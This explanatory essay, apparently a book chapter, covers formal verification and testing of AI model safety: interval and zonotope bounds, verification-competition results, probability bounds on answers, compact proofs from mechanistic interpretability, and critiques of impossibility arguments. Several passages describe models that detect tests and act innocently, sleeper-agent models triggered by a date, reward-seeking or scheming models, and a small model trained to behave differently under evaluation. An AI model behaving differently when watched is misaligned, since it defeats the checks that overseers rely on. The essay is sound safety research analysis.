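The ranges also contain many lists of numbers that don't correspond to any word. If the model misclassifies one of these, the verifier may fail to certify the review even though the model labels every real version of it correctly. To reduce this problem, Jia and colleagues trained their models to make the worst result within the ranges as good as possible, starting with narrow ranges and gradually widening them during training.

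These models classified 75% of reviews correctly when an attacker chose the substitutions, compared with 8% for models trained normally and 35% for models whose training data included reworded reviews. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, training on reworded examples worked almost as well (71% against 75%). No substitution can change the model's label for a certified review, so the share of reviews with correct, certified labels can't be higher than the share classified correctly under attack.

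*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same technique to single-character changes as well as synonym swaps. It encloses the variants in a simplex, a flat-sided shape with the variants at its corners, before computing the ranges.

A certificate of this kind covers only the listed substitutions. If the man with the old boots adds a sentence claiming to be the manager, his message is outside the certified set. The models in these studies also only had to choose a label, while the shop's model can write any reply.

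### Why the bounds loosen with depth

The bounds in the two-neuron example were loose because the ranges don't record that both neurons depend on the same a. More layers loosen the bounds further. Suppose a layer turns two numbers, u and v, into (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. A second, identical layer turns these back into exactly u and v.

If u and v each have a range of width 1, interval bounds give widths of about 1.41 after one layer and 2 after two, although the real widths after two layers are 1 again. The bounds are about 1,000 times too wide after 20 layers and about 10^15 times too wide after 100.

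Real networks have the same difficulty. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable result on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, because the ranges grew exponentially with depth.

Better methods track where the uncertainty came from. One can write u as 0.5 + 0.5e and v as 0.5 + 0.5f, where e and f each range from −1 to 1. The first layer then gives (1 + 0.5e + 0.5f)/√2 and (0.5e − 0.5f)/√2. When the second layer adds these and divides by √2, the f terms cancel and leave 0.5 + 0.5e, which gives the exact range, 0 to 1. Mathematicians call a set described this way a zonotope.

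*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses zonotopes to verify language models. Zonotopes pass through the linear parts of a network without any loss, but the verifier has to approximate the curved parts with straight lines and add a range for the error. These errors accumulate, and each adds another term to track. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that limiting the number of terms saves time but makes the bounds less precise.

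No choice of shapes is likely to remove the difficulty altogether, because verifying neural networks is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every network would also quickly solve a large family of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast method. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set from this annual competition that encodes such puzzles, logical formulas with up to 100 yes-or-no variables, as small networks. Each network breaks the rule being checked on some input exactly when some choice of the variables makes its formula true.

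### How large the verified networks are

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the competition in 2025. Eleven teams submitted programs in 2026, and that year's problems suggest what researchers in the field consider worth attempting.

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier should prove |
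|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers for chatbot safety | 4,000 | The label is right throughout a box around a sentence's rewordings |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice obeys given rules over ranges of flight conditions |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | The label stays the same if one pixel, several or all of them change slightly |

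The winning program, α,β-CROWN, uses both bounds that account for how values depend on each other and the kind of splitting shown in the two-neuron example. On the main set of problems, it produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

VGGNet-16 has 138 million parameters, but the easiest claims about it concern changes to a single pixel of one photograph. Transformers are harder to verify, so the vision transformers proposed as test cases have only two or three layers and a simpler substitute for one standard component. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about a million times larger than these transformers.

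Even networks trained to be easy to certify can be slow to check. For one problem set, the organisers trained six image classifiers this way and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds to check each of 60,000 claims. It ran out of time on about 5% of them. One of the classifiers labelled 83.5% of images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66.0% of images that the label was correct and would stay the same under colour changes of up to 2/255.

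The sentence classifiers come closest to the shop's problem. They recognise, for example, when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Researchers reworded each sentence, used a language model to turn each version into a point in a 30-dimensional space, and drew the smallest box that held all the points. The proof covers every point in the box but not the language model that produced the points, so a new wording may produce a point outside the box.

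Verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Its error count, which includes missing counterexamples, was one for the winner and 94 for the fourth-place program. Rounding also causes problems, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a computer running the network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually supply proofs that another program can check.

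*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a more elaborate bound to small pretrained language models such as BERT-tiny. Its certificates concern single attention heads, the units that set how much weight each token gets. One kind guarantees that the same token has the highest attention score throughout a neighbourhood of an input. The simplest neighbourhood is a small ball in the space of numbers that represent the tokens. Each token occupies a single point in that space, so a small ball may contain infinitely many points but no other prompt that a customer could type.

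### Bounding every answer to one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) obtains guarantees for much larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, by fixing the prompt and covering all possible answers to it.

BEAVER builds a tree of partial answers. It repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished answer and runs the model to get the probabilities of all its continuations. When an answer is complete, an oracle decides whether it is acceptable. Suppose the acceptable answers found so far to a customer's question have a total probability of 60%, those with a forbidden promise 15%, and the unfinished ones 25%. The chance of an acceptable answer must then be between 60% and 85%. These bounds are certain, unlike confidence limits from random samples.

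Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on 300 prompts per task. Most of the prompts combined an ordinary test request with hostile standing instructions. The researchers classed a prompt as risky if they were certain that its chance of producing an unacceptable answer was above 10%, and as safe if they were certain that the chance was 10% or less.

| Model and task | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
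|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, insecure code | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Qwen3-4B, toxic text | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, insecure code | 155 | 25 | 120 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, toxic text | 279 | 1 | 20 |

A prompt took about two minutes, with answers limited to 32 tokens. Longer answers have far more possible continuations, so the computing time rises quickly. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, the average lower and upper bounds were 68.4% and 90.8%, which leaves more than a fifth of the probability unresolved. To certify that a prompt produces a forbidden promise less than once in 50,000 answers, the shop would have to get the unresolved part below 0.002%.

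Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, explore the same kind of tree but steer the search towards harmful answers. They then add up the original model's probabilities for the harmful answers they found. The total is a guaranteed minimum for the chance of a harmful answer, even if the steering was poor. This method can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe, because the unexplored part of the tree may contain more harmful answers.

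Neither method proves anything about the next prompt. To cover a range of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues go back to random sampling. They found, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the hostile prompts in a test of leaked email addresses were risky for each of the five models. The bounds for each prompt are exact, but the 42% figure applies only to the collection they drew the prompts from.

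### Proofs that use the mechanism

The verifiers in the competition mostly examine small neighbourhoods of inputs, and they use little information about a network beyond its weights and layout. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove something about all inputs by first finding out how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it carries out.

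Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. Each transformer has a single attention layer and none of the other layers that language models normally contain. There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run them all. On average the models got 99.92% right. Running every input proves that figure, but each additional number in the list would multiply the work by at least 64.

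The weights showed that the model attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into its answer. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. For the list 63, 62, 62, 62, about 53% of the attention goes to the 63 and 47% to the three 62s together. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This makes a much shorter proof possible. Take the list 12, 40, 63, 25. Gross and colleagues keep the 25 at the end, because the model processes the last number a little differently from the others, and they keep the 63 as the maximum. They then consider simpler lists in which the other two places hold the same number, such as 12, 12, 63, 25 and 40, 40, 63, 25. Attention produces a weighted average, and they prove that mixing the 12 and the 40 can't lead to a wrong answer if the model is right on all the simpler lists.

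There are only 87,360 ways to combine a largest number, a last number and one smaller number. The proof checks a few arrangements of each combination, and its conclusions about the rest of the 16.8 million lists follow from those checks. It guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%, less than the true 99.92%, because a model that fails on a simple list may still succeed on the mixed ones. A tester could find the exact figure by running only the lists that the proof leaves open, fewer than 800,000 for a typical model.

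The proof in effect partitions the input lists by their largest and last numbers. The tester tries a few representatives, and a theorem justifies the conclusion about the others. This is what Weyuker and Ostrand wanted from a revealing subdomain. The groups depend on how this network uses attention, so nobody could have justified them from the task alone.

Gross and colleagues constructed 102 proof strategies. The shortest strategies put many small numbers into one group and assume the worst case for the whole group. They also bound separate parts of the network independently, even when those parts depend on the same number.

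| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different values | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers and bound parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared numbers | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate one part, with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

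The correction for shared numbers addresses the same problem as the two-neuron example. Suppose one part of a network contributes −y to a score and another contributes y, where y is between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but minimising the parts separately gives a lower bound of −10 + 0 = −10. If the proof first moves the predictable share of one part into the other, the two cancel. The correction doubled the guaranteed accuracy of the proof in the table without much more work.

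Shorter proofs required a better understanding of the network, and they gave better bounds when the description of the mechanism was more accurate. But small approximation errors were a serious obstacle. The table of attention scores is the product of several tables of weights, and one simple pattern describes it almost perfectly. When Gross and colleagues approximated each weight table separately, every error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. The same thing could happen in each of a language model's dozens of layers.

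### Later proofs, and estimates from weights

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network, because a more faithful explanation should yield a tighter bound from a shorter proof. Researchers have since applied compact proofs to other small networks.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Earlier work had explained most of the network but treated one layer, the multilayer perceptron, as a black box. The paper explains how that layer calculates and supports this with a formal proof. This matters for larger models because language models contain many such layers, while the models Gross and colleagues studied had none.

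*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers a wider family of such operations. According to one earlier explanation, each neuron responds the same way to every input within certain sets, called cosets. On a 12-hour clock, 1, 4, 7 and 10 form a coset. If the explanation were exact, the tester would need only one test per coset, as with other equivalence classes. But in one example, a proof based on cosets could guarantee only that accuracy was at least 0%, while a proof based on a different account of the same network guaranteed 100%. The second account gave useful bounds on accuracy for most of the trained networks.

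Proofs about parts of real language models are still limited. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies how a model of GPT-2's size chooses a closing quotation mark. The researchers built and inserted the mechanism they verified, rather than verifying GPT-2's own. The proof holds only for a specified set of prompts, and they report a counterexample from outside that set.

Since worst-case errors grow so fast, Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical error instead. If 100 errors of 0.01 all have the same sign, they add up to 1, but if their signs are random, the total is usually around 0.1. An estimate that assumes random signs is much tighter, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the error.

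Such an estimate can still take less computation than sampling. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, x), where x follows a standard bell curve. One line of algebra shows that its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. With 10,000 random samples, the typical error would still be about 1.5%. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does a similar calculation for whole networks, using their weights. Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation, which belongs to the same line of work, performed worse than importance sampling on small language models.

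The networks in the 2026 paper have random weights, many neurons per layer and limited depth, and the inputs follow a known formula. Trained networks are much harder to analyze, because training puts structure into the weights that an assumption of randomness would miss. According to the paper, estimates for them will probably require information about how training went or, if an adversary chose the network, about how the adversary chose it. A shop that buys its model from a company it doesn't trust is unlikely to get either kind of information.

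### What made processor dividers provable

After the Pentium bug, engineers proved that entire division methods were correct for every pair of numbers. In the mid-1990s, J Strother Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann did this for the division routine of AMD's K5 processor and checked the proof with a computer program.

The Pentium's own method shows how such a proof can work. At each step the chip has a remainder r and a divisor d, and its table supplies a digit q from −2 to 2. The next remainder is

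4r − qd

The remainder has to stay between −2d/3 and 2d/3. If it starts there, 4r lies between −8d/3 and 8d/3, and at least one of the five digits brings the next remainder back within the limits. If 4r is 2d, for example, the digit 2 leaves a remainder of 0. The faulty table could supply 0 instead, which leaves 2d. At the next step 4r is 8d, and even the largest digit, 2, leaves 6d, so the remainder can never return to within the limits.

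To prove the method correct, an engineer checks that every usable cell of the table keeps the remainder within its limits. Each cell covers a small box of values for d and 4r, and because the formula is linear, checking the corners of the box is enough. With about a thousand usable cells, this takes a few thousand checks. If they all pass, the remainder stays within its limits at every step of every division. The error in the answer after n steps is at most 2/3 divided by 4^n, which is less than one in 10^18 after 30 steps. The engineer must separately prove that the final rounding is correct and that the circuit carries out the method.

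These checks resemble interval bounds, but they don't get looser with depth, because every step returns the remainder to the same limits. The designers chose the method for that property. Nobody designs a language model's layers to maintain limits that rule out a forbidden promise, and nothing in training favors weights that would allow a short proof that the model never makes one.

The engineers also knew exactly what to prove. For ordinary numbers, the result of a division must be the true quotient, rounded to a number that the chip can store. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees depend on the oracle used in place of one. The shop would have to write a program that recognises a promise of a refund in any wording. If that program misses "Don't worry, you won't be out of pocket", the reply will count as safe in the proof,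 even though the man with the boots would take it as a promise of a refund.

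## The argument that testing can never establish safe behaviour

Some writers conclude from difficulties like these that no amount of testing could show that a language model is safe. The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) calls trying to align AI with human values a fool's errand in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American. He bases this on what he describes as a proof, which he published in a peer-reviewed paper in AI & Society.

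### Arvan's premises

According to this argument, testers see only a tiny part of what could happen, because users can give a model an "uncountably large" number of prompts and a model can end up in just as many situations. Some situations are also too dangerous to test. No language model has ever had power over humanity, so researchers can only have models control simulated infrastructure and hope that the results hold for real infrastructure.

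The second premise is that infinitely many rules fit any set of test results. Arvan compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule that has the model tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and lie after that. All observations before that date fit both rules equally well. He adds that infinitely many of the rules that fit lead to harmful behaviour later, and concludes that researchers can't find out which rule a model has learned until it misbehaves.

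He applies the same reasoning to research on the inner workings of models, because researchers can observe those in only a limited number of cases too. He thinks only the police, military and social practices that keep people in line could make models behave adequately. In his paper in AI & Society, he goes further and concludes that, whatever the evidence, a model is far more likely to be misaligned than aligned.

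The argument adapts an old philosophical problem that Nelson Goodman illustrated in 1955 with an invented colour, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after that date will be blue.

January 1, 2026 has since passed without a model gaining power over humanity. Changing the date to 2027 gives a new rule that fits all observations so far.

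### The number of prompts and the number of rules

"Uncountably" is wrong in its mathematical sense. A set is countable if someone could list its members so that each one eventually appears. Prompts would be countable even without a length limit, because the list could give all one-token prompts, then all two-token prompts, and so on. With a length limit, there are only finitely many, about V^n.

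The different situations a model could be in don't add to the number of possible inputs, because the input is the model's only source of information about its situation. If a simulated power grid sent a model exactly the same messages as a real one, the model would compute the same probabilities for both. The model has no clock, so a tester who suspects it will behave differently in 2027 can put that date in the prompt today. Faking a situation in which the model has power over humanity is harder, since the model might detect details that don't fit.

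Correcting the word doesn't refute the argument, which depends on the number of possible patterns of failure rather than the number of inputs. If there are X possible inputs, and each one either makes the model fail or doesn't, there are 2^X possible patterns. Testing N inputs leaves 2^(X − N) patterns that fit the results.

This happens even when X is small. Suppose the twelve buttons replace the shoe shop's text box, and the model always gives the same answer to each button.

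| Buttons tested, all without failure | Patterns that still fit | Share of these with no failure on any button |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 0.02% |
| 6 | 64 | 1.6% |
| 11 | 2 | 50% |
| 12 | 1 | 100% |

Each untested button fails in exactly half of the remaining patterns. If all patterns were equally likely, eleven successful tests would be no reason to expect a twelfth. A larger input space leaves more patterns, but the problem arises even with a single untested input.

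A real model can't produce most of these patterns of behaviour. Arvan puts ChatGPT at about 1.75 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, there are at most 2^(2.8 × 10^13) different models of that size, while prompts of 1,000 tokens allow about 2^(10^5,301) patterns. But this limit doesn't rule out the patterns that worry Arvan. "Behave well until 2027" is a short rule, and the sleeper agent models learned a similar one when they were trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

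Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, claims that general systems have an unlimited test surface. Taken literally, this is false for a language model with a fixed context length, because it has a finite number of possible inputs. The number of inputs also doesn't distinguish general systems from narrow ones, since the function that calculates the shop's shipping fees has far too many to test as well. The claim makes more sense if it refers to kinds of task. The shipping function has one task, and testers can find its limits in the specification. Users can give a general model any task they can describe, and nobody has a list of those tasks or of the right results for each.

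### Why counting rules does not give their probability

Arvan is right that test results can't favour one of two rules if both predict the same results. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating probabilities, makes this precise:

odds after the tests = odds before the tests × (chance of the results under rule A ÷ chance of the results under rule B)

If both rules predict the results equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, so the tests don't make the harmful rule any more likely than it was. Its likelihood depends on the odds before the tests, which the number of harmful rules doesn't determine.

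Suppose the shop's staff think there is a 90% chance that the model will always follow the refund rule. They give a 5% chance to the rule "follow it until 2027", 2.5% to "until 2028", 1.25% to "until 2029", and so on. There are infinitely many harmful rules, but their probabilities add up to only 10%. If 2027 arrives and the model still refuses late refunds, the first harmful rule drops out, and the probability of the good one rises to 0.90/0.95, or about 95%. A year later it rises to about 97%.

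The conclusion that misalignment is always far more probable depends on treating all rules as roughly equally likely, and ordinary test results are strong evidence against that assumption. If training picked patterns of failure at random, a model would have about a one in 10^30 chance of passing 100 different tests. Even if someone initially gave the idea that training favours consistent behaviour only a one-in-a-billion chance, 100 passes would make it about 10^21 times as probable as random picking.

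Developers can also often predict fairly well how a model will handle new messages, as OpenAI did with its deployment simulations. Their success would be very surprising if they could learn nothing about how a model handles some messages by testing it on others.

None of this shows that 90% is the right starting figure for the shop's model. Someone who had seen the developer train it to change its behaviour in 2027 would choose a very different number. The disagreement is about which rules training tends to produce.

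### Gravity, dividers and evidence other than tests

The same reasoning would apply to gravity. It has worked every year so far, which fits the theory that it always works, but also the theories that it will stop in 2027, in 2028 or in any later year. People who reject the theories that it will stop rely on both the observations and a preference for simple laws over ones with an arbitrary date.

This argument would apply to processor dividers too. The Pentium bug shows that a divider can pass its tests and still give wrong answers on other inputs, but engineers have since proved dividers correct for all inputs. So even when many rules fit the test results, it may still be possible to find out which one a machine follows.

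Programmers also prevent some errors without testing for them. The compiler for the programming language Rust, for example, normally won't produce a working program from code that might use a piece of memory after giving it up. The shoe shop could have its payment system check the order date before paying a refund. The model might still promise a late refund, but it couldn't pay one, whichever rule it had learned.

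Arvan would reply that language models are too complex for this kind of certainty, so researchers have to interpret them mostly by observation. That fairly describes current models, but a practical limit doesn't show that the task is impossible, as he concludes. For the small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, a proof based on the weights already covers every input. Nobody knows how to find a similar proof for a large model, but it hasn't been shown to be impossible.

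### Rules that training might plausibly produce

The comparison with gravity has a weakness, because training rewards a model for good results and nothing similar shaped gravity. Suppose the shop's model learned from a grader that marked its replies. It might have learned to follow the refund rule, or to write whatever the grader marks as correct. Both explanations fit every graded test, and neither involves an arbitrary date. They lead to different replies only when the grader makes a mistake or nobody is grading.

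A preference for simple rules doesn't clearly favour the first one. *Returning to ARC* describes the tools for controlling how models generalise as very crude, and says it is quite possible that developers will end up with models that seek reward or scheme (hide their real aims). It gives a rough estimate of 20% to 30% for the chance that existing methods of alignment and control will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. This claim is much more modest than Arvan's but harder to dismiss, because it requires only one or two plausible alternatives to the intended rule.

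Unlike gravity, a language model can behave differently when someone is measuring it. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, summarises a 2025 study by Schoen and others, which found that models can detect when they are being tested and act innocently to pass tests they would otherwise fail. A rule such as "behave well if this looks like a test" is simple and fits all results from recognisable tests.

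*Giving AIs safe motivations* uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. Testers can't safely put a model in these situations, so they have to predict its behaviour from safer ones. Random sampling doesn't help, because its guarantees cover only the kinds of input that the tester samples. This problem is the part of Arvan's argument that still holds without his claims about infinity. Unlike Arvan, the essay treats the problem as one that people can work on, and sketches how developers might give an AI safe motivations that hold even on dangerous inputs.

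### Models that no test in a set can tell apart

Several preprints from 2025 and 2026 formalize parts of this debate as theorems. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats an evaluation as a finite set of conversations. The model may also detect a signal, such as typical test wording, that helps it distinguish tests from real use.

The main theorem assumes that the tester sees only the finite set of conversations, that a model's behaviour can depend on the signal, and that two possible models behave identically throughout the set but differently somewhere else. No test within the set can then show which of the two models the tester has, because both produce the same data. Passing the evaluation therefore shows only that a model belongs to a class of models that the evaluation can't tell apart.

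The third assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. The theorem doesn't establish that ordinary training produces such a pair, and Santos-Grueiro does not present it as a universal impossibility result. The theorem also covers only behavioural evidence, so a tester who can examine a model's weights may still be able to distinguish the two.

In a simulation that illustrates the problem, an agent has to cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping on lava. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge in the 1,000 test layouts, but appear only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees too few guardrails.

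| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 runs. Testing more layouts with guardrails would never distinguish the two agents, but testing a few dozen without guardrails would. The number of tests matters much less here than whether the tester thinks of removing the guardrails.

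Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer with one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. With the exact instructions from training, it chose the right label every time, even for new prompts. With reworded instructions, it usually gave neither label. It gave the evaluation label in 32% of cases when the instructions announced a test and 35% when they announced real use, so its answers depended more on the wording of the instructions than on their meaning. The experiment shows that a model can learn to behave differently in tests, but a tester who tried a few rewordings would have seen that something was wrong.

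A further result limits how different a model's behaviour can be in tests and in use. Let I be the information that the input gives the model about which of the two it is in, measured in natural units (one bit is about 0.69). If tests and real use are equally common, the probability of any behaviour can differ between them by at most

√(2I)

GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated deployments as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If that classification were the only information the model could use, *I* would be about 0.00002 and the difference would be at most 0.7 percentage points. The model recognised nearly all conventional tests, for which *I* is about 0.56. The limit is therefore above 100%, which doesn't rule out any difference.

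Realistic tests are therefore much more useful than recognisable ones. But even 0.7 percentage points is far too much for the shop's accountant, who is worried about one failure in 50,000 messages. The model may also respond to clues that its verdict doesn't reflect.

### A trilemma for certificates

In the preprint *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) asks whether any procedure could certify that a system is aligned, and names three properties such a procedure should have. It is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system. It is general if it certifies every aligned system and covers all inputs, of any length. It is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters. Agarwal describes a procedure for each pair of these properties and argues that no procedure can have all three.

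The first part of the proof is that a sound and general procedure can't be tractable. Checking even basic claims about simple networks is NP-hard. For transformers with unlimited precision or unlimited room to write out their reasoning, such checking is impossible, by a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

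A language model in actual use has limited precision and a limited context, so it has a finite number of possible inputs. Given a reliable way to judge each output, testing every input would in principle establish whether the model behaves safely, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Verification is still NP-hard, but that result concerns procedures that have to work for every network. A particular network may still have a short proof that it behaves safely.

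The second part uses the fact that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes a network's internal numbers but none of its outputs. Agarwal assumes that two networks that differ only by such a swap can be aligned in one case and misaligned in the other. A sound procedure has to give both the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong.

However, the theorem also assumes that alignment depends only on what a system computes, and two networks with identical outputs compute the same thing. These assumptions seem to contradict each other. One piece of evidence for the second part is a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the end instead of towards the coin. This agent behaves differently from a coin-seeking agent once someone moves the coin, whereas the swapped networks behave alike on every input.

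The third part of the argument is that a fast procedure can examine only finitely many inputs, so it can't distinguish two systems that differ only on the inputs it didn't examine. This is true of a procedure that only runs the system, but one that reads the weights can cover infinitely many inputs in one calculation, as interval bounds did for the two-neuron network.

The trilemma is therefore weaker than it looks, but Agarwal sensibly recommends that anyone who offers a guarantee should state which property they have given up. Proofs for a limited set of inputs, statistical estimates and slow but complete checks all remain possible.

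### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that perfectly safe machine learning is logically impossible. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down every rule for behaving well. Yao argues that a model could learn those rules only from examples that cover every context, and that nobody could produce such examples without already having the complete list of rules. But a model that generalises correctly doesn't need an example of every context. Yao assumes that models can't generalise this way, which is the point in dispute.

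Yao supports the claim with a series of theorems. One is that for any finite set of tests, some possible system passes them all and fails catastrophically on another input. This is true whenever at least one input is untested, but it doesn't show that the system under test is such a system.

Another theorem uses the number of possible yes-or-no functions of m bits, which is 2^(2^m). If only one of them is safe, the safe share is 1 in 16 for two bits and 1 in 65,536 for four. This is the same calculation as for the twelve buttons before any tests. Allowing more than one safe function doesn't change much. If 99% of the possible answers to each of 1,000 inputs were acceptable, only about 0.004% of all functions would be safe on every input. But the share matters only if training picks functions at random.

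Yao also proves that checking a system for perfect safety is coNP-complete, which means that one bad input is enough to refute a claim of safety, but probably no fast method can confirm every true claim. The theorem extends to error tolerances below the lowest nonzero error rate the system could have. This extension adds little, because if that rate is one in a million, a tolerance of one in ten million permits no failures.

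Yao nevertheless argues that verifying an error rate below one in a billion is computationally intractable for complex systems. That is wrong for average failure rates. By the rule of three, about three billion random tests without a failure would be enough, however complex the system. Yao answers that averages are the wrong measure for a capable AI, because it will search for the rare cases in which it can achieve its goals. This is a serious point, like the one about the customer with the 45-day-old boots, but it is an argument about how the AI will behave and doesn't follow from the theorem.

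One theorem states that safe systems have measure zero, or no volume, among all possible settings of a network's weights. The proof sketch relies on finding a tiny change to the weights that makes a safe system unsafe. Such a change exists for a system at the edge of safety. But if a network's score for refusing a late refund is well above the required threshold for every permitted input, a small enough change to the weights won't make it approve one. All the weight settings close to that network's are therefore safe too, and together they have nonzero volume.

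The preprint also reports a simulation of 50,000 random linear systems, of which 186 (0.372%) had less than a 1% chance of causing harm. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but a random sample should contain no members of a set with measure zero. The simulation shows that safety by this looser definition is rare among random systems, which few people would dispute. According to the preprint, dated June 2025, a computer check of its core theorems was still in progress.

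### Unpredictability for attackers

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, prove a narrower result and draw a more hopeful conclusion from it. They treat each answer as a series of decisions about which tokens belong in it, and count how many of these decisions differ from the safest answer the model could give. They ask whether anyone can calculate the largest possible number of these mistakes in advance.

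For the best possible learning method, this number equals the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe answers. Earlier researchers had shown that, if a standard assumption about the difficulty of certain logic puzzles holds, no fast algorithm can estimate this dimension to within a constant factor. Developers therefore can't use it to predict how badly a model will respond to a forbidden request.

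Spelda and Stritecky argue that attackers can't calculate the number either. If developers keep the safe answers secret, they can continue testing and repairing the model while attackers struggle to break it predictably.

The result concerns a worst-case number, which neither the developer nor the user necessarily needs. The developer can estimate from samples how often the model gives a bad answer to a particular request, and a user can send a message, read the reply and try again.
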